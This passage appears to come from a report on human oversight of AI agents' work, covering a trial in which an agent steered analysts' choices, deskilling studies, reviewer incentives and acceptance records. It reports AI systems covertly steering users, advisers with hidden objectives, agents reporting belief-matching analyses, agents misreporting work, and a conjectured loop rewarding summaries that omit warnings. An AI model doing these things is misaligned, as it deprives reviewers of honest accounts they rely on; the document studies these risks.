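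But the four earlier choices had already shaped the number on which the analysts based their recommendation. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Herdağdelen and colleagues predicted whether each analyst would recommend extending or ending the service, using only the sides the coin had assigned on those four choices. They were right for 82% of the analysts, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right for 61%. An agent can therefore affect a conclusion without arguing for it, and a reviewer who starts looking closely only at the final recommendation has started too late.

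### What the analysts wrote afterwards

After the task, the analysts explained their choices in writing. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. But 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Analysts who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as the others.

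The analysts were not necessarily hiding anything. Someone who has to justify measuring yield per hectare will give reasons for it, and those reasons are equally good whoever thought of them first. The analysts may also have been persuaded. Herdağdelen and colleagues acknowledge that the trial cannot distinguish persuasion from going along without agreeing.

A manager reading the explanations later would see a competent analyst giving sensible reasons, with no sign that the analyst would probably have given equally sensible reasons for the other option if the coin had landed the other way. In *AI advice and expert judgment*, Turner (2026) concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. Turner, a data scientist, also points out that an analysis can have correct code and calculations and still depend on judgement calls its author barely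 considered.

The agent's conversation log would show more than the written explanation because it records who raised each option first. Comparing the two would reveal which arguments the analyst had taken from the agent, but not whether the analyst had thought them through.

### How far the result reaches

Ordinary agents may influence analysts less than this one did. The researchers had told it to take a side and argue for it, and it rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. Without that instruction, an agent might mention both options, or it might pick one without comment, which could influence the analyst even more. The trial did not measure how often people follow an agent that has only its default preferences.

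The trial also used one model, Claude Opus 4.8, and one task with synthetic data. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and people tend to defer more in a field they don't know. Just under a third had two years of analytical experience or less. However, neither research experience nor education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI reliably predicted who would resist the agent, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial.

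The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering a plan in advance stops researchers from choosing the analysis that gives the most striking result, and late registration gives less assurance that they didn't. The 72-point result is too large for such a choice to explain, but the late registration is a reason for more caution about the borderline result for the recommendation.

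The trial also provides little evidence about how experts review faulty work, because none of the assigned options was wrong. The 86% therefore doesn't measure the share of an agent's mistakes that experts would accept.

### Fewer serious errors

In the trial, 6% of the analyses done with the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55% of those done without it, IT之家 reports. Analysts who used the agent were also faster, with a median time of 65 minutes instead of 90.

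This comparison was not randomised, because 11 of the 61 analysts recruited chose to work without the agent. The 55% is about six of those 11. The 11 may have differed from the other analysts in skill, motivation or familiarity with the tools. The gap is too wide to be chance, and an agent that writes reliable code would plausibly reduce coding errors. But the trial can't show how much of the gap the agent caused.

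If most of it is real, an organisation that banned the agent to protect its analysts' independence would probably get worse analyses. It would be better for the agent to write the code and for people to decide the few questions that determine the answer.

### Whether following a good argument is a fault

It isn't obvious that the analysts did anything wrong. They were new to farming, both options were defensible, and an adviser gave them an honest reason to prefer one. People take such advice from colleagues every day. 新智元 quotes Alex Imas of Google DeepMind, who called the result classic subliminal manipulation, but that seems too strong for an agent that made its case openly and that the analysts were free to question.

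When a question has a right answer, following an agent can make people more accurate. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, studied security analysts who sort emails that employees have reported as possible scams. Analysts who received an agent's verdicts and explanations were 77% more accurate than a control group and found up to 6.5 times as many real scams per minute. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent, so the size of the gain may be overstated. Still, a reviewer who ignored the agent's explanations on principle would probably have done worse.

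In Anthropic's trial, a coin decided which case the analysts heard, and most accepted whichever one it was. This is a problem because the facts about the cooperative never changed, and a good argument should be less convincing when the facts are against it. Analysts learned that there were good reasons to measure yield per hectare, for example, but they would have needed to hear both cases to judge whether those reasons were better than the reasons to measure yield against costs.

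Tossing a coin is a fair way to choose between two equally good options when little depends on the choice. In the trial, however, the choices could move the estimate across the board's threshold, and the board had asked for an analyst's judgement. If the board had known that the answer depended on an arbitrary choice, it might have asked to see the estimate both ways. The failure is therefore less in the analysts' reasoning than in what the board would have believed about it.

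People can trust an adviser just as much when the option it promotes is worse. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues, who had 233 people consult an AI adviser about everyday decisions such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling criticism at work. Each decision had one option designed to be the best and three inferior ones. Some advisers had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option, and they raised the odds that people would prefer it roughly five- to eightfold. Between 76% and 87% of participants, depending on the adviser and the type of decision, still called these advisers helpful. Finding an adviser helpful is evidently a poor test of its advice, though the figures may not carry over to reviewers because the participants were not professionals reviewing work in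 their own field.

Agents can make things up, as Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) notes. They can also misreport their work or press a reviewer to approve it, though human reviewers have caught such attempts.

For minor choices, going along with the agent is sensible. When a choice could change the conclusion, the reviewer should be able to make the best case for the option the agent did not recommend. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could present the strongest argument for each side, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. Reviewers can also write down which option they favor before they see the agent's answer.

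### How an agent's beliefs affect its analysis

In Anthropic's trial, the researchers gave the agent its preferences. Agents also have their own beliefs, which can change what they find in the same data. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave four agents identical numbers under different descriptions, in 1,800 runs across three subjects.

One task was to determine from 20,000 synthetic health records whether an exposure caused throat cancer. Different versions of the records labelled the exposure as alcohol use, Covid-19 vaccination or "exposure X". In every version, the exposure nearly doubled the odds of cancer. The records also included follow-up visits and medication from after the exposure. Adjusting for these as if they were background differences between patients shrinks the estimated effect and can make it disappear.

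Yang had asked the agents beforehand which claims they considered more likely. The agents then found harm most often under the alcohol description, which matched their beliefs, and least often under the vaccination description, which conflicted with them. The same pattern appeared in tasks on election fraud and military forecasting. Some agents also ran more analyses or chose different statistical models depending on the description, most clearly in the medical task. The differences shrank but did not disappear when Yang specified the question more tightly and made it more obvious which variables came after the exposure.

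Relying on prior beliefs is sometimes reasonable. A careful human analyst would also want stronger evidence to conclude that a vaccine causes cancer than to conclude that alcohol does. But people often give an agent a dataset to find out what it shows. In this case, the dataset showed harm, and an agent that reported none was wrong about it. A reviewer could easily miss the mistake, because adjusting for extra variables looks thorough. Yang points out that the beliefs behind such a choice appear neither in the task nor in the record of the decision.

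In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tested whether reviewers could spot this kind of selection. They gave agents opposing beliefs on four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and told every agent to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds, seeing its earlier results, and then chose one to report.

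In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results. The results diverged as each agent decided what to try next, and the agents widened the gap by reporting models that suited their beliefs. For instance, two agents saw almost the same small negative link between immigration and support for welfare, and each responded as a competent researcher might. The agent with the anti-immigration belief took the link as evidence that immigration reduces support. The other suspected that differences between countries explained it, and adjusted for them.

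A separate AI reviewer checked the 160 reports for errors serious enough to make a result untrustworthy and passed 137. Miao and colleagues then gave 40 of the reports to people with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field, with three reviewers for each report, and at least two of the three passed 31 of them. The human reviewers often disagreed, so the exact share is uncertain. Reports reflecting opposing beliefs passed the AI review at similar rates, so the review did not narrow the gap between them. The reviewers saw a summary of the final model, about as much as a reader of a published paper would see, which could not show whether the agent had passed over 99 others.

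A stated belief had little effect in *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026). When researchers gave two coding agents an anti-immigration belief and the same immigration question, the agents' average estimate moved only from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, whereas human researchers' estimates had shifted in the direction of their politics. The length of the search may explain why this result differs from that of Miao and colleagues, whose agents also agreed at first and diverged only as they kept going. If so, a reviewer would learn a lot by asking how many analyses the agent ran before the one it reported.

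Miao and colleagues propose measuring the selection directly with an m-value, the probability that a reasonable analysis of the same data would produce a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. To estimate it, they have agents run and log many plausible analyses. If only 3% of these give a result as strong as the reported one, the m-value is 0.03, and the reviewer has reason to ask why the agent chose that analysis. When Miao and colleagues applied the method to the human teams' reported analyses of the immigration question, 13.5% fell among the most extreme 5%. The method depends on the agents covering the reasonable options fairly, which is difficult if they keep making the same choices.

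### Several approvals and one premise

Herdağdelen and colleagues also ran the agent in Anthropic's trial repeatedly without assigning it a side, and in 91% of runs it made the same four analytical choices and the same recommendation.

If many people use that agent, its default can become the answer most of them give. Suppose three analysts each choose between two ways to measure productivity. If each is equally likely to pick either one without an agent, all three will agree 25% of the time. If they all use an agent with the same default and each follows it 86% of the time, as in the trial, they will agree about 64% of the time (0.86³ + 0.14³). Real agents may be less insistent than the one in the trial, which would lower the figure. But a manager who sees three matching reports would naturally take them as three independent judgements, even though most of the agreement comes from the agent.

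Relying on the agent's account also weakens a chain of approvals. If two reviewers each miss half of the faulty outputs and their misses are independent, only a quarter of the faults get past both. If both start from the agent's summary and accept the same premise, they will tend to miss the same faults, and at worst half still get through. A second reviewer of the faster app would also time repeat visits and get 0.4 seconds. A second approval is worth more when the second reviewer starts from the original request or has the job of challenging the result.

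Herdağdelen and colleagues warn that teams using the same model could produce a false consensus, which could affect research on AI safety itself. Balisagar (2026), in *The Damages Expert’s New Blind Spot?*, raises a similar concern about court cases in which each side hires an expert to value a loss. Courts have long worried that experts favour whoever pays them, and rely on the opposing expert to expose this bias. If both experts favour the same AI model's output, neither has much reason to question the assumption they share.

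## Lost skill, little time and the cost of saying no

An alert reviewer who forms an opinion before reading the agent's summary can still accept faulty work. They may no longer know enough to recognise the fault, or their manager may have allowed them only a few minutes to decide. They may also see the fault but find that rejecting the work is harder for them than accepting it. These problems come from the job itself, so they affect every review the person does.

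### Skill that fades without practice

Bainbridge expected operators to lose skills they no longer used. The best-known measurement of this with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the video. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare what doctors found without AI in the three months before it was introduced with what they found without it in the three months after.

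Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

Lost skill may not be the reason. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been more tired or more rushed. Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists, which could also have changed who was examined. Even with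 the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier. This suggests that something besides skill may have changed, though the difference could be chance, and less attentive doctors might do worse with AI too.

Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. A doctor who is used to waiting for marks on the screen might search less thoroughly on days when there are none. If so, the effect should fade once the AI is gone.

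A Norwegian trial fits that explanation. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% after, a difference that could be due to chance. The less experienced doctors also showed no significant loss. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' loss may be temporary, because those doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided work was measured, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. However, the Norwegian results for experienced doctors are also compatible with a lasting drop of about five percentage points.

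The evidence that experienced professionals lose skill is limited. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of this, the Polish one.

Some loss of skill may also be harmless. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter about the Polish study, describes "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise less of what a tool does reliably and pay more attention to other things, such as whether they have seen the whole bowel lining. On this view, the change becomes unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues called their own study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for better trials.

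Code review depends on being able to work out why a program fails. Losing that skill matters much more for a reviewer than forgetting the exact spelling of a command, because agents rarely get the spelling wrong and a test would catch it if they did. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that people regularly work with the AI switched off, and that their performance with and without it be recorded separately. An organisation could do the same with code by having reviewers occasionally fix a bug unaided, though the evidence doesn't yet show how much practice would be enough.

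### Beginners who never learn the task

The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 developers, more than half of whom had at least seven years of programming experience. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library new to them. Half, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on finding errors, reading code and understanding the library's concepts.

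The developers who used AI scored 17% lower on the quiz and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. Shen and Tamkin attribute the other group's higher scores to running into errors and resolving them without help. The quiz tested skills a reviewer needs, and the developers who used AI were weaker in them even though they had just produced working code with the library.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter more than whether they had one. The researchers watched every screen recording and sorted the AI users into six patterns of use. In three of them, people stayed mentally engaged, for example by asking for explanations, and average scores were between 65% and 86%. Average scores in the other three were between 24% and 39%. However, the developers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn from the start.

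Other studies support this. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes trials with a total of 1,222 participants in which AI help improved immediate performance but made people worse at working alone afterwards, by about 0.42 standard deviations. The harm was concentrated among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. The paper also describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes that found the opposite overall. Among 211 participants, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. But again the gains went to people who had used it to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access.

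Beginners can also learn from a tool that points things out while they do the work themselves. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those who trained without it, although the study covered only six doctors.

An agent is closer to the assistant that hands over a solution, since its purpose is to return finished work. People may remember little of the finished work they receive. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who programmed with AI and 26 who did not. Immediately afterwards, 48% of the AI group could accurately recall a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 85% of the others. In a later test, 41% of the AI group could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the others.

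A manager can easily overlook the gap because the assisted work looks competent. In a logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people did worse later without AI than their performance with it suggested. Yao (2026) makes a similar point in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, using the records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming contests. Two programmers can submit the same AI-assisted work even if one has used AI to support practice and the other to replace it, but evaluations that prohibit AI appear to distinguish between them. An organisation choosing reviewers should therefore look at what candidates can do without AI.

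### What it costs to say no

A reviewer who has the skill to notice a problem and suspects that an output is faulty can still accept it with one click. Rejecting it means explaining what is wrong, waiting for a new version and reviewing that too, while a colleague may be waiting for the feature.

Let q be the chance, in the reviewer's judgement, that the output is faulty. L is again the loss if the fault escapes, r is the cost of rejecting the output, and s is the share of the loss that falls on the reviewer. To keep the example simple, assume that the reviewer bears the whole cost of rejecting and that a rejection always prevents the loss. The two decisions then have different thresholds:

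- The organisation gains from a rejection when q × L > r.
- The reviewer gains from a rejection only when q × s × L > r.

If rejecting takes half an hour and an escaped error causes 20 hours of work, the organisation should want a rejection whenever the probability of an error, q, is above 0.5 / 20, or 2.5%. If the reviewer has to do only one of those 20 hours, the reviewer's threshold is 0.5 / 1, or 50%. A reviewer who is 30% sure that something is wrong would therefore save time, on average, by accepting the work. Few people make this calculation explicitly, and many care about more than their own time, but these incentives still favour acceptance.

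Blame can add to the difference. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI also quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, imagines an expert who overrules an AI system, turns out to be wrong and has to defend the decision. Agreeing with the AI may seem less risky, because then the expert at least did what the system recommended.

### An experiment that made rejection harder

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of extra work on 2,784 people recruited online in the United States. Participants saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, and judged whether the value was correct. The researchers had prepared the values themselves to control the errors.

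They varied three things independently, which produced eight groups:

| What varied | One condition | The other condition |
|---|---|---|
| Work after flagging an error | None | Enter the correct value |
| First three values | All correct | All wrong |
| Pay | £1.95 | £1.95 plus a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10% |

The researchers then measured performance on the other seven tables, four of which had wrong values.

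People who had to enter the correct value accepted more wrong values but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but accuracy was the same in both conditions in a statistical model that accounted for differences between participants. Beck and colleagues emphasise the extra misses in their abstract and leave out the fall in false alarms. The extra work seems to have made people want more evidence before they objected, much as people do in visual search when faults are rare.

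Whether that trade is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If missing an error does far more harm than sending back sound work, a review process can become more accurate and still cause more harm overall. Faults are probably much rarer in agents' work than in this experiment, so accuracy would depend mostly on how reviewers handle sound outputs and could stay high even if they missed a larger share of the faults.

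The bonus made no meaningful difference. It was small and only a tenth of participants could win it, so the result does not show that incentives never matter. The task may also have been too hard for extra effort to help, since a bonus can make people look more carefully but can't give them knowledge they lack. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules.

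Seeing three wrong values at the start did not make people noticeably more careful either. Their general attitude to AI predicted their performance better than any of the three conditions or demographic background. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with less favourable views missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct values. The researchers could not assign people their attitudes, so another trait that sceptics share might explain part of the difference.

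A company that lets its keenest AI users volunteer as reviewers may therefore be choosing people who miss more errors. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like those who favoured AI, which suggests that an ordinary pool of reviewers would not be especially sceptical. But the participants were online workers judging ten tables, and a professional who knows the subject might be less influenced by their general attitude to AI.

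To make objecting easier, Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people judge the values and another correct them. With an agent's work, a reviewer could flag a suspicious change with one click and leave a colleague to investigate. Based on the same evidence, this would probably catch more faults but also send back more sound work. It best suits high-stakes outputs, where catching more faults justifies the extra false alarms.

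### Formal authority and real authority

Reviewers rarely choose how much time they have. Someone who has six hours a day to review 50 outputs has about seven minutes for each. A manager who sets that target largely decides how thorough the reviews will be, even if the reviewer is free to reject any output.

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over the decision real authority. In their 1997 model, a superior can choose among projects but has to spend effort to learn which are good. A subordinate can also investigate and recommend one. If the superior has not learned enough to choose, the best option is usually to approve the recommendation. With E as the chance that the superior is informed and e as the chance that the subordinate is, the subordinate has real authority with probability:

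(1 − E) × e

If a reviewer understands 80% of outputs well enough to judge them independently and the agent always makes a recommendation, the agent effectively decides the other 20%. If a higher target means the reviewer understands only 30% of outputs that well, the agent decides 70%, even though nobody has changed the approval rules.

This can be sensible. In the model, a busy superior gains from following a well-informed subordinate who wants much the same thing, and an organisation may gain from following a good agent. But the superior in the model knows when they are uninformed. A reviewer who has read a fluent summary may think they have understood the work, and the organisation may mistake the approval for an independent check.

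A manager can hold real authority too. If a release date is fixed and everyone expects approval, a reviewer who objects has to justify the delay. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing targets that reward output volume, rewarding careful review instead, and separating reviewers from those who benefit from approval. These remedies are plausible, but the small-bonus experiment gives little reason to think that a reward alone would be enough.

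### When a rule requires a human

Many laws and policies assume that a person with formal authority will provide protection. Green (2022) examined 41 policy documents from around the world in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Canada, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk AI system. Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of certain high-impact decisions that use facial recognition.

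According to Green, most research suggests that people cannot reliably do what human oversight policies ask of them, so the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. An agency can adopt a questionable tool because a person will review its results, then blame that reviewer when something goes wrong. The reviewer is accountable because they have formal authority, even though the vendor and the agency have shaped most of what the reviewer could realistically decide. Time pressure makes this worse, because the overseers "have many cases to review", as Green says in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

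Green proposes instead that institutions justify an algorithm before they use it. An agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is appropriate and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The explanation would then have to be open to public review, and the agency could go ahead only after approval.

Some of Green's criticism applies less well to agents. Green's main examples are tools that help judges, police officers and welfare agencies make decisions about people, where nobody can run a test to see whether a decision was right, whereas a code reviewer often can. Requiring public approval would also be excessive for most internal software. But the demand for evidence applies equally to a company that relies on its reviewers, because a rule that someone must approve every change is not evidence that they will review it effectively.

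### Whether overseeing agents weakens the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues combine several of these causes to argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Overseeing an agent requires knowledge of the subject, awareness of what the agent is doing and the ability to think critically about it. People develop and maintain these abilities by doing the work that the agent now does. As the abilities decline, people rely more on shortcuts, such as treating a plan as a faithful account of what the agent will do. The better the agent becomes, the less prepared its overseer is for the rare case that needs intervention.

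Hurried approvals could also create a feedback loop, because developers commonly train language models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how users respond. Suppose an agent can end a task with either the summary "All tests pass" or a fuller one that adds that nobody has tested first visits to the page. If hurried reviewers approve the short version 95% of the time and the fuller one 80% of the time, training on approvals will favour the version that omits the warning, even if nobody intends it to. Future reviewers then receive less of the information that might have made them stop and think.

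The evidence for the steps varies:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People who rely on AI lose skill or fail to gain it | Measured, with mixed results for experts and stronger results for learners |
| Less skilled reviewers miss more faults in agents' work | Plausible, with only indirect evidence |
| People approve more readily as reviews accumulate | Measured, though for code it may partly reflect justified trust |
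| Training treats careless approvals as successes | Conjecture |
| Agents trained this way produce work that is easier to approve and harder to judge | Conjecture, supported by an analogy with flattery |

The analogy is that people prefer and trust models that validate them too readily, so training on their preferences can reward flattery. This is a reasonable concern, but Mitchell and colleagues themselves call the loop "potential". A direct test would be to train two copies of an agent, one on approvals from hurried reviewers and the other on approvals from careful ones, and compare how much each discloses about problems in its work.

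The phrase "oversight degrades the overseer" also overstates the evidence. Most studies of skill cover people who let AI do a task, and few cover people who review the result. Careful review might build skill, since the developers who questioned their assistant's code learned more than those who just accepted it. If the harm comes from lost practice and superficial checking, the remedy is to do some tasks unaided and review fewer outputs more thoroughly, but that would make things worse if oversight itself caused the harm.

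### Adaptation, better tools and alignment

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. A search engine, they argue, returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a long plan is under way. They also point to self-reported declines in attention, a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with AI, and the speed at which agents are changing.

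Reading a document does differ from authorising an action, but the rest of the reply is weaker. People are poor judges of their own skills, and brain connectivity during essay writing is weak evidence of whether someone can find a fault in code. The Norwegian trial also suggests that some effects may disappear. But adapting does not necessarily make people better reviewers. Reviewers on GitHub adapted to agents by approving more and commenting less, and they can learn little without feedback about the errors they miss.

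Another objection is that better explanations, logs and interfaces will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these will help, but reply that a reviewer needs time and knowledge to use an explanation, which may itself be wrong or anchor the reviewer's judgement. They add that no interface can fix an impossible workload or put the right person in the job. This is their most convincing reply, and it fits the finding that participants missed most of the errors that required an understanding of the rules. It is less convincing for tools that remove the need for judgement, such as a rule that blocks any command to delete customer records.

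The last objection is that alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people want, will make human review unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that current laws and safety frameworks require oversight anyway. They also argue that training on human preferences cannot replace review if the people giving feedback approve whatever is fluent and agreeable.

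A legal requirement doesn't show that review is useful, as Green's criticism makes clear, and the point about feedback depends partly on the unproven loop. Better alignment would also reduce the share of faulty outputs, perhaps enough that a full review of routine work would no longer be worthwhile. But an organisation needs evidence before it can safely stop reviewing an agent's work, and producing that evidence requires someone who can recognise a fault. Even a well-aligned agent can misunderstand an ambiguous request.

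## What to write down when an output is accepted

When a reviewer approves an agent's work, the software usually saves the reviewer's name and the time. If the work later proves faulty, nobody can tell from those two facts whether the reviewer lacked the skill to see the fault, had too little time to look for it, or noticed it and considered it harmless. An acceptance record can help distinguish these cases. It is a written account of who accepted what, on what evidence and why.

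### Logs, approval stamps and acceptance records

Suppose an AI company wants to let 50 outside testers try a new chatbot. Its rules require that the chatbot first refuse at least 95% of a fixed set of 500 harmful requests. A researcher called Lindqvist asks an agent to run the test. The agent sends the requests, uses a second model to classify the answers, and reports that the chatbot refused 492 of the 500, or 98.4%. Lindqvist accepts the report, and the trial can begin.

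This could leave behind up to three records:

- An automatic log lists what the agent did, including every request, answer and command.
- An approval stamp shows who clicked "approve" and when.
- An acceptance record explains why Lindqvist thought the report was good enough.

A complete log of 500 answers doesn't show that anyone read any of them, and neither does a stamp. Auditors, who check companies' accounts, have a similar problem when they initial each finished step of an audit. The background to *AS 1215*, a documentation standard from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US-listed companies, explains that proper documentation should support those initials. Without a log, though, an acceptance record depends on the reviewer's memory. If Lindqvist writes "read 100 answers" and no log exists, nobody can look up those answers.

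### A bare record and a checkable one

The least Lindqvist could write is "Reviewed, looks good". The table sets that beside a record that a colleague could check.

| Field and question | Bare record | Checkable record |
|---|---|---|
| Output and version: what did the reviewer accept? | Safety report | Safety report, version 3, on chatbot build 412 |
| Agent and settings: what produced it, and in how many attempts? | – | Test agent 2.1 with the standard instructions. Two runs, the first of which crashed after 130 requests |
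| Decision: what will people do because of it? | – | Let 50 outside testers use build 412 for four weeks |
| Inspection: what did the reviewer look at, and what not? | "Reviewed" | Read all 8 failures and 100 of the 492 refusals, chosen at random (list attached). All 100 were real refusals. Did not read the other 392 or the agent's code |
| Independent evidence: what supports the result besides the agent's own account? | – | The server's log shows that build 412 answered the requests. Sent it 40 new requests directly, and it refused all 40 |
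| Alternatives: what else could the reviewer have decided? | – | Wait two weeks for a test of long conversations. Count partial help as a refusal, which would have raised the total to 495 (kept the stricter count) |
| Weaknesses: what is wrong with it, and why is that tolerable? | "Looks good" | The test used single requests, but testers will hold long conversations. Staff will read flagged conversations daily and can withdraw access within minutes |
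| Objections: who disagreed, and what came of it? | – | Brandt: the model may have seen the 500 requests in training. The 40 new requests answer this in part. Brandt accepts the trial but not a public release |
| Reopening: what would make the decision out of date? | – | A new build, a wider release, or a tester who gets seriously harmful help |
| Name and time: who decided, and when? | Lindqvist, 12 November 2026, 16:42 | Lindqvist, 12 November 2026, 16:42 |

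The longer record gives the size of the sample and how Lindqvist chose it, so a colleague can check whether the sample supports the conclusion. If a random sample of n items contains no errors, we can be about 95% confident that the error rate in the whole set is below 3/n. With 100 answers the limit is 3%, so at most about 15 of the 492 supposed refusals are probably something else. That leaves at least 477 refusals out of 500, or 95.4%, just above the required 95%.

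If Lindqvist had read only 30 answers, the limit would have been 10%, or about 49 answers. The chatbot might then have refused as few as 443 requests, or 88.6%, so the inspection would not have shown that it passed. Lindqvist could truthfully have written "Reviewed, looks good" after either inspection.

The 100 answers came from a file that the agent produced, so they can't show whether the agent tested the right model. If the agent had tested last month's build by mistake, its report would have been just as consistent. The server's log is better evidence of which model the agent tested, because the agent did not write the log.

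The number of attempts matters for a similar reason. Reviewers in the experiment by Miao and colleagues could not see how many analyses the agent had passed over. If Lindqvist's agent had run the test nine times and reported the best result, the 98.4% figure would be much weaker evidence.

The record also has separate entries for the known weaknesses and for what Lindqvist did not inspect. Lindqvist knows the test left out long conversations and has a reason to tolerate that, but knows nothing about the agent's code. Without the words "did not read", a colleague would probably assume someone had checked the code and might not look at it again.

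The decision field limits what the acceptance covers. Evidence good enough for 50 testers whose access the company can withdraw may not be good enough for a million users. Someone who finds only "safety test: passed" six months later could easily use it to justify the public release that Brandt opposed.

### Could an outsider follow it?

Auditors have kept detailed records for decades because investors rely on conclusions they cannot check. In the UK, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) regulates auditors and sets the rules for these records. Under its *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 230 (Revised June 2016)* (2025), an auditor must write down enough for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand the work the team did, the results and evidence it obtained, and how it reached its conclusions on significant matters. This reader must have practical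 audit experience and a reasonable understanding of the client's industry, so the file does not have to explain the basics.

The standard also requires auditors to identify the particular items they tested. They must record who did the work and when, and who reviewed it, on what date and to what extent. If they found information that conflicts with their conclusion on a significant matter, they must document how they dealt with it. A spoken explanation can clarify the file but can't replace it.

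For the chatbot report, the outsider would be another safety researcher who took no part in the test. "Reviewed, looks good" would not help them repeat the review. With the longer record they could repeat most of Lindqvist's work, but only because Lindqvist attached the list of the 100 answers. Without the list, they would know how many answers Lindqvist had read but not which ones.

The outsider has to be able to understand the decision but doesn't have to agree with it. Another researcher might follow every step and still think that a test of long conversations was worth a two-week delay. With the record, they can object to that choice without repeating the whole review.

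In the United States, the PCAOB's *AS 1215* contains the same test, adapted from a standard for government audits. The documentation must show that the work "was in fact performed". Auditors must keep information that contradicts their final conclusions on significant issues, and a team member who disagrees with the conclusion should document the disagreement. Brandt's objection therefore stays in Lindqvist's record, even though the trial went ahead.

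Both standards also restrict later changes. UK auditors have 60 days after signing their report to assemble the final file, and cannot delete anything from it until the retention period ends. In the US the limit is now 14 days, down from 45, and auditors must keep the file for seven years. They may add to it later but must give the date, their name and the reason. Bramwell writes in *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly* that the shorter US deadline leaves less opportunity to alter files improperly. Software teams can get much of this protection from version control, which dates every change.

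### The FRC's guidance on agents

In March 2026 the FRC published guidance on how audit firms should handle agents and other tools built on language models. It was the first such guidance from any audit regulator, according to ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements*, from an accountants' professional body. The law firm DAC Beachcroft points out that it creates no new standards and instead explains how the existing ones apply. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) is mainly for the central teams that develop these tools, and it covers three risks to the quality of an audit:

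- The output may be deficient, for example because the model invents a fact or leaves one out.
- People may misuse a sound output. An auditor might take a tool's summary of the leases in a set of contracts for a summary of the whole contracts, and so overlook other obligations.
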